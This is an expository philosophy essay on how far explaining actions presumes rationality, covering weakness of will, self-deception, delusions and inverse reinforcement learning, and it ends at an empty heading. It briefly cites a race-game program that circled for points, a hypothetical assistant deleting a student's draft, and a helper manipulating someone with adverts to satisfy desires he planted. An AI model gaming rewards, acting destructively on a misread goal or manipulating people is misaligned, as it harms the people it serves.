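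The formula from the bakery example shows how weakness of will differs from choosing erratically. Suppose the man on the tram rates removing the danger at 3 and saving himself the trip at 5. With β = 1, someone who acted on those ratings would go back about 12% of the time. Lowering β toward zero would make his choices more erratic and he would go back more often, but never more than half the time. Now suppose that his desire to remove the danger moves him as strongly as if he had rated it at 8. He will then go back about 95% of the time. An observer who saw only his actions would conclude that he was rational and cared more about other walkers than about his own time. To detect weakness of will, the observer needs evidence besides the man's actions of what he judged best.

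Amen defends Davidson by arguing that Heil has described weakness of will without saying where the inconsistency is. On Davidson's theory, an intention is an unconditional judgment in favour of an action. It conflicts with the principle of continence, but not with the conditional judgment that another action would be better. Amen argues that if the intention and the principle were both active in an undivided mind, we would have to say the person accepted an open contradiction. Davidson thinks an interpreter who says this is always mistaken.

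This is a good defence for those who already accept Davidson's theory of intention. Someone who thinks that intending to do something is different from judging it good has no contradiction to remove, so Heil's explanation may be enough. Amen also places the desire and the intention in separate parts of the mind, so that the desire can cause the intention without being a reason for it. But the desire *is* the speaker's reason for the insult. It seems better to put the desire and the intention in one part of the mind and the principle that the speaker ignores in another, which also fits Davidson's own description more closely.

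An interpreter can explain the insult without settling this dispute. On both accounts, the speaker acted against his own judgment and insulted Wayne because he wanted to.

### Carlos and his driving test

Self-deception resembles weakness of will, except that the agent forms a belief, rather than an intention, against his better judgment. Davidson's example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has been discouraging. Carlos knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm, but he realises that the evidence as a whole points to failure. Because he finds that thought painful, he dwells on the evidence that he will pass, pushes the rest into the background and eventually comes to believe that he will pass.

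Much of this is sensible, since Carlos has a good reason to avoid painful thoughts and turning his attention elsewhere is a good way to do it. But a reason to want a belief is not evidence that the belief is true. Carlos now believes that he will pass while still thinking that his evidence favours failure. This violates the requirement of total evidence, that we believe the hypothesis best supported by all the evidence we have. Davidson calls this failure weakness of the warrant. Self-deception occurs when someone has a motive to bring about this failure in himself and does so. A simple wishful thinker need not do anything, since his wish may produce the belief directly.

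Davidson thinks Carlos cannot literally be lying to himself. A liar intends to hide from his hearer that he is misrepresenting what he believes, and Carlos could not act on an intention while hiding it from himself.

Other accounts of self-deception make Carlos's state of mind less strange. David Pears suggested that a self-deceiver must forget, or otherwise conceal from himself, how he came by his belief. Kent Bach denied that a self-deceiver can still believe that the evidence weighs against his belief. Davidson replies that, on either view, the self-deceiver's final state of mind would be consistent. He also thinks that Carlos has to keep working at his belief because what he remembers and observes keeps casting doubt on it. Carlos would have no motive to do this, Davidson argues, if he had forgotten the evidence. Probably some self-deceivers forget the evidence and others don't. Carlos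 hasn't forgotten it if he crosses the street whenever he sees his instructor.

In an extreme case, Davidson accepts that a man believes he is bald and also believes he is not, but not that the man believes he is both bald and not bald. A boundary in the man's mind keeps the two beliefs apart. Gozzano asks whether this is compatible with Davidson's holism, the view that a belief gets its content from the beliefs around it. Carlos's beliefs that he will pass and that he will fail both depend on the same beliefs about cars, examiners and tests. Davidson answers that the parts of the mind overlap, so these shared beliefs can belong to both parts. This makes his position consistent, but if the parts share almost everything, the boundary seems to add little to the fact that Carlos doesn't put his two beliefs together.

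Carlos's self-deception defeats the presumption of rationality only for beliefs that bear on his chances of passing. An interpreter can still presume that his other beliefs fit his evidence, and can still use the self-deceived beliefs to explain what he does. If Carlos buys a car before the test, it is because he believes he will pass, and if he quietly renews his bus pass the same week, it is because he believes he won't. But an interpreter who can choose between two opposite beliefs can explain anything. The interpreter should therefore say when each belief will guide Carlos, for example that the pleasant one guides what he tells his friends and the unpleasant one guides what he does alone, and then check whether this holds in new cases.

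### Whether people believe their delusions

Delusions are harder to fit into a pattern of reasons. Someone with Capgras delusion says that a person close to them, often a spouse or parent, has been replaced by an identical-looking impostor. The condition can accompany schizophrenia, dementia or a brain injury.

In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that such patients recognise a familiar face but do not have the usual emotional response to it. In 1997 they and two colleagues tested five patients by measuring the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises slightly with emotional arousal. Most people respond more to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, but these patients did not. This makes the delusion easier to understand, because the woman's husband looks like himself but does not feel familiar to her. It cannot be the whole explanation, however, because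 some people with damage to the frontal lobes also lack the response and do not think that anyone has been replaced. Many researchers therefore suppose that Capgras patients have a second impairment, which prevents them from rejecting the idea.

Some patients who say that an impostor has replaced their husband act on the claim, and a few have attacked the supposed impostor. Others go on living with him, never call the police and show little concern about where their real husband has gone. If these patients believed what they say, we would expect them to be frantic.

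The psychiatrist German Berrios concluded that delusions are "empty speech acts" rather than beliefs. The philosopher Gregory Currie proposed that a deluded patient imagines something and mistakes her imagining for a belief. This would explain why she doesn't call the police, since we don't usually report what we only imagine. Davidson's constitutive claim also counts against calling her state a belief, since that state has so few of the connections that a belief about one's husband normally has. But it is harder to see why someone who only imagined an impostor would attack him.

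Lisa Bortolotti, in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), argues that delusions are beliefs, and that they are continuous with ordinary irrational ones. People without mental illness hold beliefs that conflict with one another, cling to prejudices despite good evidence against them, and fail to act on convictions they profess. We don't usually conclude that they lack these beliefs. Bortolotti argues that the same faults therefore do not show that delusions are not beliefs, even if delusions have them to a greater degree.

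Her argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from a patient's irrationality alone that she doesn't believe her delusion, but it doesn't show that every patient believes what she says. A patient who never calls the police may be frightened or apathetic, or may have learned that nobody takes her seriously. To find out whether she believes it, we could look at what she does when acting on the delusion takes little effort or risk. If she locks the bedroom door, hides her jewellery and stops calling the man by her husband's name, she probably believes that he is a stranger. If she does none of these things and chats with him about their wedding, Currie's proposal becomes more plausible. If she treats him as a stranger on some occasions and as her husband on others, there may be no exact answer, as with the boy at the lemonade stand.

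The dispute also concerns whether deluded people respond to evidence. Both sides have often assumed that they do not. Carolina Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, argues that they have the capacity to respond but that something masks it, such as a strange experience, a strong motive or a bias in reasoning, much as packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. If she is right, delusions could be beliefs even if every belief must be capable of responding to evidence. Føllesdal could then say that a deluded person still has a disposition to correct her mistakes, though it seldom shows.

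A clinical trial by Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2021) gives this view some support. They studied 130 people with persistent delusions that others meant to harm them. Half received a therapy that included going into feared situations without their usual precautions, to find out whether they were safe. The rest received friendly conversation. By the end of treatment, the therapy had reduced patients' conviction in their delusions more than the conversation had. But the therapy could also include help with sleep, worry and self-confidence, so something other than the new evidence may have changed their minds. The result also may not apply to Capgras delusion, since a woman who is told repeatedly that the man is her husband still has the strange feeling whenever she looks at him.

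Like Carlos's self-deception, a delusion of this kind defeats the presumption that beliefs fit the evidence, but only for beliefs about a particular subject. If the woman locks her door because she believes that a stranger is in the house, we can explain her action in the usual way and presume that she is instrumentally rational. If she says that he is a stranger but asks him to look after her purse, we also cannot presume that she acts on what she says. We may still be able to explain why she gave him the purse, if she was about to go swimming and wanted someone to look after it.

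### Freud's id and the limit of intentional explanation

Gibson, whose argument about irrational modules came up earlier, uses Freud's id to describe one in detail. It works as follows:

1. An unmet need, such as hunger, produces a wish for food.
2. The wish produces a hallucination of food.
3. The hallucination produces a belief that the wish has come true.
4. The belief brings a feeling of pleasure, and the wish subsides.

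This part of the mind would be irrational whenever it worked normally, without interference from any other part. Gibson adds that it could develop before more realistic ways of thinking, as Freud supposed the id does. An infant's mind might then consist of little else, which would contradict Davidson's claim that whatever has beliefs is largely rational. Gibson's argument requires only that such a mind be scientifically possible, even if Freud was wrong about infants.

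If we knew that the infant was hungry, we could predict what she would hallucinate and that she would calm down for a while. But the third step, her belief, makes the process irrational, and Gibson reports that Sebastian Gardner reconstructs Freud's theory without it. In Gardner's version, the hallucination produces pleasure directly and the infant doesn't believe anything. She still hallucinates food and calms down, so her behaviour gives us no reason to add the belief. A defender of Davidson can therefore accept the process and deny that it involves irrational beliefs.

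Gibson may be right about the belief, but he grants that these processes are automatic and are not actions. The infant's wish causes her to hallucinate food, much as a worry might cause a headache. She doesn't hallucinate in order to feel better, so we can explain the hallucination without presuming that she acts rationally. Even if the id is a counterexample to Davidson's constitutive claim, then, it doesn't show that we can explain actions by beliefs and desires without presuming any rationality.

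Gibson also discusses a case that W. E. Cooper took from Gilbert Harman. A man called Napoleon starts with true beliefs about cats and dogs, but each day one of his beliefs about cats becomes a belief about dogs, and one of his beliefs about dogs becomes a belief about cats. In the end all his beliefs about them are false. An interpreter who must take him to be right as often as possible would have to say, from about halfway through, that he has merely swapped the meanings of "cat" and "dog". Cooper objects that we could recognise him as mad. This seems right if, for example, he learned the words normally and we have watched the change, but it depends on our still understanding him about everything else. If he puts out a bowl of milk and says it is for the dog, we can explain this by his false belief that dogs like milk, because we still understand what he means by "milk" and what he is doing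 with the bowl.

Gibson suggests extending the change to all of Napoleon's beliefs, and to the connections between his attitudes and his behaviour. If it went far enough, he might put the bowl on his head, call it Tuesday and walk into a wall. As with the woman who said that rye was a kind of weather, we would have no idea what he believed or wanted, so no intentional explanation would be left, though a neurologist might be able to tell us more. He might still have beliefs that nobody could identify, but they would make no difference to how we explained what he did. But if he later asked for water, drank it and stopped asking, we could explain at least that behaviour by his wanting a drink.

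## When neither the goals nor the rationality of the agent is known

In most of the bakery calculations so far, the observer either assumed how rational Ana is and worked out which bread she prefers, or knew which bread she prefers and worked out how rational she is. Suppose he knows neither, but has watched her for so long that he can say how often she would go to each bakery in any circumstances. He still can't work out either one without further assumptions.

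The problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which researchers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, often so that a machine can help achieve them. Researchers usually assume that people are rational apart from random mistakes, as in the formula for Ana's choices when β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without this assumption.

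### Policies, reward functions and planners

They describe an agent in three terms:

- *A policy* (π) says what the agent does in every situation she could be in. Ana's policy includes what she would do if the park were closed.
- *A reward function* (R) gives each action in each situation a number, which says how much the agent wants it.
- *A planner* (p) turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's rationality and all her biases.

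A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p produces π when given R, that is, if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. So if the observer puts no limits on what Ana's planner could be, he cannot rule out any goal. Whether she wants rye or wants above all never to touch it again, she could have a planner that sends her across the park.

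Some rival pairs of planner and goal would remain even if we excluded planners that ignore their goals, on the grounds that they are hardly planners. These pairs look much more like an agent pursuing a goal.

### Ana and her opposite

In the original example, rye is worth 4 to Ana and white 1, and the walks cost her 1 (near) and 3 (far). Now reverse every number. On this account of her, Ana hates rye (−4), mildly dislikes white (−1) and enjoys walking, the further the better. She also has a β of −1, so she tends to choose whatever she likes less. The table compares this with the ordinary account and with a habit that serves no goal:

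| Account of Ana | Value of going far | Value of going near | How she chooses | Chance that she goes far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | β = 1 | 73% |
| Reversed | −4 + 3 = −1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | β = −1 | 73% |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Crosses the park on 73% of Saturdays, whatever she wants | 73% |

The first two accounts agree because the formula multiplies each value by β, so the two minus signs cancel.

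The ordinary and reversed accounts also agree in any other circumstances. Suppose the near bakery replaces its white bread with rye. On the ordinary account, going near is now worth 3 and going far is still worth 1, so Ana goes far on about 12% of Saturdays. On the reversed account, the values are −3 and −1, and the prediction is the same. Her choices would then refute the simple habit, which predicted 73%. But we can replace it with a longer habit, in which she goes far on 73% of Saturdays if only the far bakery has rye and on 12% if both do. If we keep extending the habit this way, it becomes a complete list of what she does in every situation, which is her policy.

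On another account, Ana never makes a mistake. It assigns a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to anything else, and assumes that she always picks the action with the highest value. We could describe Dennett's lectern in the same way, as an agent that wants to stay where it is.

Even when the observer knows the planner, a milder ambiguity remains, which watching the agent in more surroundings can reduce. Suppose Ana gained 5 on entering the park and lost 5 on leaving it. If she cared equally about earlier and later rewards, she would take exactly the same walks as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that expert behaviour in one setting identifies a reward function only up to adjustments of this sort. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by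 other researchers showing that combining several environments narrows the possibilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the environments differ enough, an observer can apply what he has inferred to a new one without having fully identified the reward function. All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses, and the observer of Ana's Saturdays does not know this.

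### Helping Ana on the wrong account

An observer who only wants to predict Ana's walks can use whichever account he likes. The choice matters once he tries to help her.

Suppose a neighbour offers to bring her a loaf so she can stay at home. If he believes the ordinary account, he brings rye, which is worth 4 to her. If he believes the reversed one, he would rather bring nothing, but chooses white if he has to bring a loaf. If he could arrange her whole morning, he would persuade the far bakery to stock white bread and take her there, thinking that this is worth −1 + 3 = 2 to her. It is actually worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than any other trip in the example.

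A neighbour who thinks she acts out of habit assumes she doesn't mind which loaf she gets, and brings her the cheapest. A neighbour who thinks she never makes a mistake won't tell her when the near bakery starts selling rye, because he assumes she is already making the best choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the neighbour can play safe only to a limited extent. Whatever he does, there is some reward function on which he falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose one of two loaves is worth 1 to Ana and the other −1. If he picks the wrong one, she loses 2 compared with the better loaf. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, and he cannot guarantee her anything better. This result concerns the worst case and does not show that Ana is likely to have such a reward function.

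The danger is greater if the helper can change what Ana does. Suppose he runs an advertisement that makes her buy cakes. Her purchases fit two accounts. She may really want cakes whenever she has seen the advertisement, and buy them rationally, or the advertisement may make her act against her own wishes. On the first account, he has done her a favour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a helper who thinks the first account very unlikely might still expect to gain by manipulating her, because he can give her a desire that is extremely easy to satisfy.

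### Why the simplest account may be wrong

When several theories fit their data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. The reversed account seems needlessly roundabout, so we might expect simplicity to count against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

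1. *No compatible pair is much simpler than the policy.* Anyone who has a program for the planner and the reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code.
2. *Some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.* To describe Ana as having a habit, or as wanting to do whatever she does, we need only her policy and a few more lines.
3. *Reversing a pair adds almost nothing.* We put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner.
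4. *The true pair is probably more complex than the useless ones.* It has to say, for every situation, how much of what she does comes from her tastes and how much from her biases.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could contrive a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. The fourth is a conjecture. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true account of these shoppers would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes. But disagreement shows only that people's judgements add something to the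 behaviour they are judging, so the facts about Ana could still be simpler than people's opinions about her.

Even if the conjecture is false, preferring the simplest pair will not identify Ana's goal, because by the third step her opposite is about as simple as she is. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either. Some have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the habit and the woman who wants to do whatever she does, but not a reversed pair, since its two parts are about as complex as the originals.

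### Evidence that could separate goals from rationality

The theorem concerns someone who has evidence only about behaviour and makes no assumptions about planners. It does not imply that Ana has no real goals, or that nobody can find out what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it with Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is, but the comparison is slightly misleading, because what Ana wants is ordinarily a fact about her, though what she *should* want may be a question of value. Facts other than her behaviour may bear on what she wants.

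An observer can add what he knows about people in general. Human beings constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, such as that people seldom hate the food they cross a park to buy. This conclusion may be a little hasty, because each of us seems to know at least one person's goals and mistakes partly from the inside, and could generalise from there, as Ludwig suggested. Either way, the assumptions have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. Even if people agreed, they could be wrong,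 and what we know about people may not apply to an agent unlike us.

The observer can also ask Ana what she wants. If the neighbour brings white bread, she will probably tell him that she wanted rye. But her policy already includes what she would say, and a defender of the reversed account can reply that she wants him to believe she hates rye and, as usual, chooses the worst means to her end. The observer must again presume that she answers sensibly. That is usually safe when the question is about bread, but less safe when it is about how rational she is, because people tend to overlook their own biases and their answers can depend on the order of the questions.

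Looking inside the agent could separate two explanations that predict the same action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call his bet or fold. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she probably will lose. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. In that case, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she wants him to win.

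To read the program this way, we need to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Nothing in a brain is labelled, so a neuroscientist trying to work out what its activity represents would probably start by observing how that activity varies with what the person sees and does, and would then need assumptions about what the person was trying to do at the time.

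We may be able to learn what an agent is for from its history, as with Dennett's chess computer. But things do not always pursue what their makers intended. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that was supposed to learn to finish a boat race but instead learned to crash round in circles, because this earned a higher score. Some researchers hope to explain human biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. But to infer people's goals this way, we would have to assume that they want roughly what evolution selected for, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is "certainly not the case".

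Finally, the observer can watch Ana when he already knows her goal. Suppose he pays her £50 if she fetches any loaf within ten minutes. If she sets off for the far bakery, he learns something about how she plans, which he can use to interpret her ordinary Saturdays. This assumes that she really wants the £50. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, object that researchers who think they know people's goals must have inferred them somehow, and may have misunderstood which biases affected what people did or said. It also assumes that she plans the same way when nobody is paying her. The card task gives us a general reason to doubt this, since people do much better at some versions than at others.

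### Learning someone's biases

Several researchers have tried to infer goals and biases together. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, considered a few biases and calculated which combination of bias and preference best explained what an agent did. One was hyperbolic discounting, which makes people much more impatient about a delay in the near future than about the same delay later. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the $100.

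Suppose Ana wants to stop eating cake but cannot resist it when she is outside the cake shop. If she does not foresee this, she takes the short street past the shop and comes home with a cake. If she does, she takes a longer street that avoids the shop. An observer who assumes she makes only random mistakes may conclude that she wanted cake in the first case and a longer walk in the second. An observer who allows for temptation can explain both walks by her goal of giving up cake.

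Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as ignoring biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. If an assistant instead explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, it may conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

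Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half also made random mistakes. A neural network then had to work out what each agent wanted. The researchers measured how much reward someone would collect by acting on the network's conclusions, as a percentage of the most that anyone could collect:

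| How the network treated the agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it always acted optimally | 67.0% |
| Assumed that it acted optimally apart from random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Learned its planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Started by assuming that it acted optimally, then revised planner and goals together | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and goals together from scratch | 2.6% |

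The last row shows what the theorem can mean in practice. The network that learned from scratch was very good at predicting what the agents would do, but almost useless for identifying what they wanted. With an agent that always acted optimally, for example, it correctly predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started from the assumption of optimal action. An observer who judged the two networks by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worse at identifying goals.

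The method that used known goals did well here, but the worlds were simple simulations, and each agent planned in the same way throughout. The neural network also planned imprecisely. For an optimal agent, the researchers recovered 98% of the possible reward with an exact model of such an agent, compared with about 87% with the network that learned from known goals. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

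Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the goal behind each one. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough examples, this method infers goals as well as the evidence allows, even if people pursue their goals very badly or merely gesture at what they want. But the people whose goals it infers later must behave like those in the examples. A network trained only on people who tend to walk towards what they like will misjudge someone who does the opposite.

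*More Than Irrational* (2025) looks for one cause of irrational behaviour, imperfect memory, and infers how an agent's memory fails from its actions. This is closer to what Thagard and Nisbett wanted from an interpreter, because it identifies what the agent does in place of reasoning well. For simplicity, the paper assumes that agent and observer both know how their surroundings work, and it acknowledges that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

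### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of Ana's rationality, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to nearly correct conclusions about what she wants. The bakery example gives a mixed answer. If she goes far on 73% of Saturdays, the formula implies that β multiplied by her preference for the far trip over the near one is 1. What the observer concludes about her preference therefore depends on the β he assumes:

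| Assumed β | How much more the far trip seems to be worth to her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| −0.1 | −10 |
| −1 | −1 |

If the true β is 1 and he assumes 0.9, his conclusion is only slightly wrong. If the true β is −0.1 and he assumes 0.1, he is off by only 0.2 but concludes that she strongly prefers a trip she strongly dislikes.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that if actions can vary continuously, like walking speeds, an arbitrarily small error in the model of an agent can lead to a very large error about her goals. Their proof constructs a contrived agent who is unusually fond of exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, as if Ana particularly liked walking at 4.137 kilometres an hour. They also prove that the average error about her goals is at most proportional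 to the error in the model, provided that behaviour responds to goals in a sufficiently regular way. For example, if valuing rye more makes her less likely to take some street, valuing it even more must not make her more likely to take that street. In the bakery example this guarantee becomes very weak as β approaches 0, because Ana's choices then hardly depend on what she wants.

They also collected data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues used this data to build a simulated player, and a program had to infer where the pad was from how that player behaved. The program's guesses improved steadily as its model of the player became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the program had to find only one number, and the researchers assume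 that a correct model would identify the goal uniquely. Their results show how much small errors matter once someone has roughly the right planner, but not how to choose between Ana and her opposite.

Systematic mistakes are more likely than random ones to mislead an observer. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that an observer who allows only for random mistakes can reliably learn what would be best for an agent only if the agent does that more often than anything else. If Ana walks past a bakery full of rye nearly every week out of habit, such an observer will be wrong about what would be best for her, however long he watches.

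In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who treated a biased agent as rational apart from random mistakes sometimes did worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and relied on his prior beliefs about her goals. But in many cases it was enough for him to know what type of bias she had, even if he misjudged how strong it was.

Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational agent can reveal more about her goals than a rational one if the observer understands her irrationality. A perfectly rational Ana would go far every Saturday, whether going far was worth 1 or 2 more to her than going near. With a β of 1, she would go far on 73% of Saturdays if it were worth 1 more and 88% if it were worth 2 more, so an observer who knows her β can tell how strongly she prefers rye. In a driving simulation, cars that planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their target speed.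 Short-sighted cars sometimes drove off the road to overtake when their goal gave enough weight to speed, which revealed that goal.

Developers of language models face a version of this problem because they often train the models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They usually assume a single β for all these judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that judgements probably affected by bias count for less. This could reduce the damage from known biases, but developers still have to recognise a biased judgement without already knowing which answer is better. Discounting a judgement also discards the information that Chan and colleagues would try to recover from it.

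An observer may also be wrong about the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an agent might do in new circumstances, given all the views of the world that fit its behaviour so far. If Ana crosses the park because she thinks the near bakery has no rye, the observer may correctly predict her Saturday trips for years and still not know what she will do when someone tells her that it has rye.

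### Whether only rationality can close the gap

Philosophers who think that we must presume rationality have argued from the same kind of ambiguity. As Grüne-Yanoff presents their argument, people's actions don't settle what they believe and want unless we assume that they are rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the first half of the argument, that an observer needs something besides behaviour to work out an agent's goals. He needs a correct assumption about how the agent's goals lead to her actions, but it need not be that she is rational. If the observer knew that Ana's β was −1, he could work out her tastes as easily as if it were 1, and Chan and colleagues' observer did better with some irrational agents than with rational ones.

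Davidson could reply that the reversed account does not describe a possible person. It says that Ana hates rye and therefore crosses a park for it, asks for it by name and complains when someone brings her white, but that is not what we mean by hating something. This reply seems right, and it rules out the reversed account without further evidence. But it does not help with the student who missed her deadline, or with the woman who takes the longer street to avoid the cake shop. In these cases, the rival accounts all describe largely rational people, and differ over whether one action reveals a taste or a weakness.

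Grüne-Yanoff would instead treat rationality as a starting assumption that an interpreter can revise, as scientists in every field revise theirs. He adds that scientists also use criteria such as simplicity and plausibility. The theorem makes such revision difficult. The ordinary account of Ana and the reversed one predict the same behaviour, so if an observer moves from the first to the second, no failed prediction could give him a reason to move back. Simplicity doesn't give him one either. He can still revise his assumptions piecemeal if he holds some fixed while he tests the others. For instance, he can take it for granted that Ana wants the £50 while he finds out how she plans.

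Shah and colleagues' most successful method without known goals started from the assumption that the agent was rational and then revised it, much as Grüne-Yanoff recommends. This method recovered 86% of the possible reward, while the network that started without that assumption recovered almost none. Rationality was therefore a useful starting point that later evidence could correct. But all 12 simulated agents were trying, more or less competently, to get what they wanted. If one of them had tended to choose the worse option, the same starting point would probably have led the network to infer the opposite of the agent's goal, and the network's predictions might have been just as good.

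## Explanations by the purposes of God or an unknown designer

When a person's behaviour fits more than one explanation, an observer can draw on what he knows about other people. Someone who explains a feature of the world by what God wanted has no other gods to compare him with, and cannot give him a task and watch how he carries it out. Gregory Dawes nevertheless argues that a theistic explanation, one that accounts for something by God's action, could succeed in principle. He thinks we can test such explanations partly because we may presume that God is rational.

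### Why God would choose the best means

Dawes's argument in *Theism and Explanation* (2009), as Monton and Philosophical Disquisitions report it, runs roughly as follows:

1. *A theistic explanation is an intentional explanation.* It names something that God wanted and claims that he acted to bring it about.
2. *So it presumes that God acts rationally.* His action must fit his beliefs and desires, be likely to achieve his goal, and take no more time and effort than it needs to.
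3. *The presumption is defeasible, but nothing defeats it for God.*
4. *God lacks the limits that make other rational agents settle for less than the best.* He has no false beliefs, can do anything logically possible, never suffers from weakness of will, and can bring things about just by willing them.
5. *So God would choose the best means to his goal.*

Dawes derives the optimality condition from this. He writes that a theistic hypothesis is a potential explanation "only if we cannot conceive of any better way" for God to have attained the goal.

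Suppose a theist claims that God flooded a valley to punish one wicked man, and the flood also drowned four thousand other people. An all-powerful God could have punished the man alone, so the condition excludes this explanation. An explanation that gives God a different goal might still satisfy the condition, but the theist has to say what that goal was. If she mentions only a mysterious divine plan, we cannot judge whether a flood was a good way to carry it out.

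Ana's β was 1, so an observer who saw her take a foolish walk could attribute it to chance. But Dawes's God would have an infinite β and would never choose the worse of two options, so a single clear case of his doing so would refute the theist's claim about his goal.

The third step is easy to accept for God as Jews, Christians and Muslims have usually conceived of him. An all-knowing and all-powerful being cannot suffer from forgetting, fever, sleepwalking or anything else that defeated the presumption for Ana. But this follows from the description of God, whereas we presume that Ana is rational partly because we have met many people. The step fails for Homer's gods, who sulk and lose their tempers, and we cannot assume it for a designer if we know nothing else about them.

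Some theists object that God is perfectly free and doesn't have to act optimally. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Dawes replies that the condition restricts the explanations we may offer, not God. This seems fair. A theist may believe that God does as he likes, but she explains nothing if she gives that answer to every apparent failure.

### The panda's thumb

Dawes's main example is the giant panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone that the panda uses to strip bamboo. The panda's true thumb was already too specialised, as a clawed digit of a meat-eater's paw, to become a grasping one. In *The Panda's Thumb*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1980) took such odd arrangements as proof of evolution, since they are "paths that a sensible God would never tread".

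*God, Gould, and the Panda's Thumb* reconstructs Gould's argument. If an omnipotent creator had made the thumb, he would have designed it optimally for its main function. The thumb is not optimal, so no such creator made it. Observers have admired how quickly and precisely pandas handle their food, which gives some reason to doubt that the thumb is poorly designed, though pandas may be skilled with a clumsy tool. The claim about what a creator would do is more doubtful, because it assumes he wanted pandas to strip bamboo as efficiently as possible.

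Dawes thinks that Gould was right to argue in this way but never said what God's purpose was supposed to be. Other purposes are easy to find. The nineteenth-century naturalist Louis Agassiz proposed that the creator kept useless organs, such as the teeth that never break through a whale's gums, to maintain a uniform plan, as architects repeat a feature for symmetry. Paul Nelson argued in 1996 that one can judge perfection only by looking at the whole creation. Many Christians also believe that nature deteriorated after Adam and Eve sinned, in which case the thumb may not be as God first made it.

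How far the thumb counts against a designer therefore depends on which purposes we think likely. Suppose that a designer who wanted efficiency would have had a 1% chance of producing such a thumb, and one who wanted a uniform plan for all bears a 90% chance. Suppose also that evolution had a 50% chance of producing it. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the purpose:

| Chance that a designer would have wanted efficiency | Chance of the thumb, given a designer | What the thumb supports |
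|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | Evolution, by 50 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | Evolution, by 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 46% | Evolution, very slightly |
| 10% | 81% | A designer, by 1.6 to 1 |

Gould in effect assumed the first row. A creationist who prefers Agassiz's purpose can assume the last row instead, and we cannot tell from the thumb alone which of them is right.

The purpose Agassiz attributes to God does lead us to expect related species to share a structure even where some of them have no use for it. But evolution leads us to expect this too, so finding such structures gives us little reason to prefer a designer to evolution.

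### Sober's demand for independent evidence

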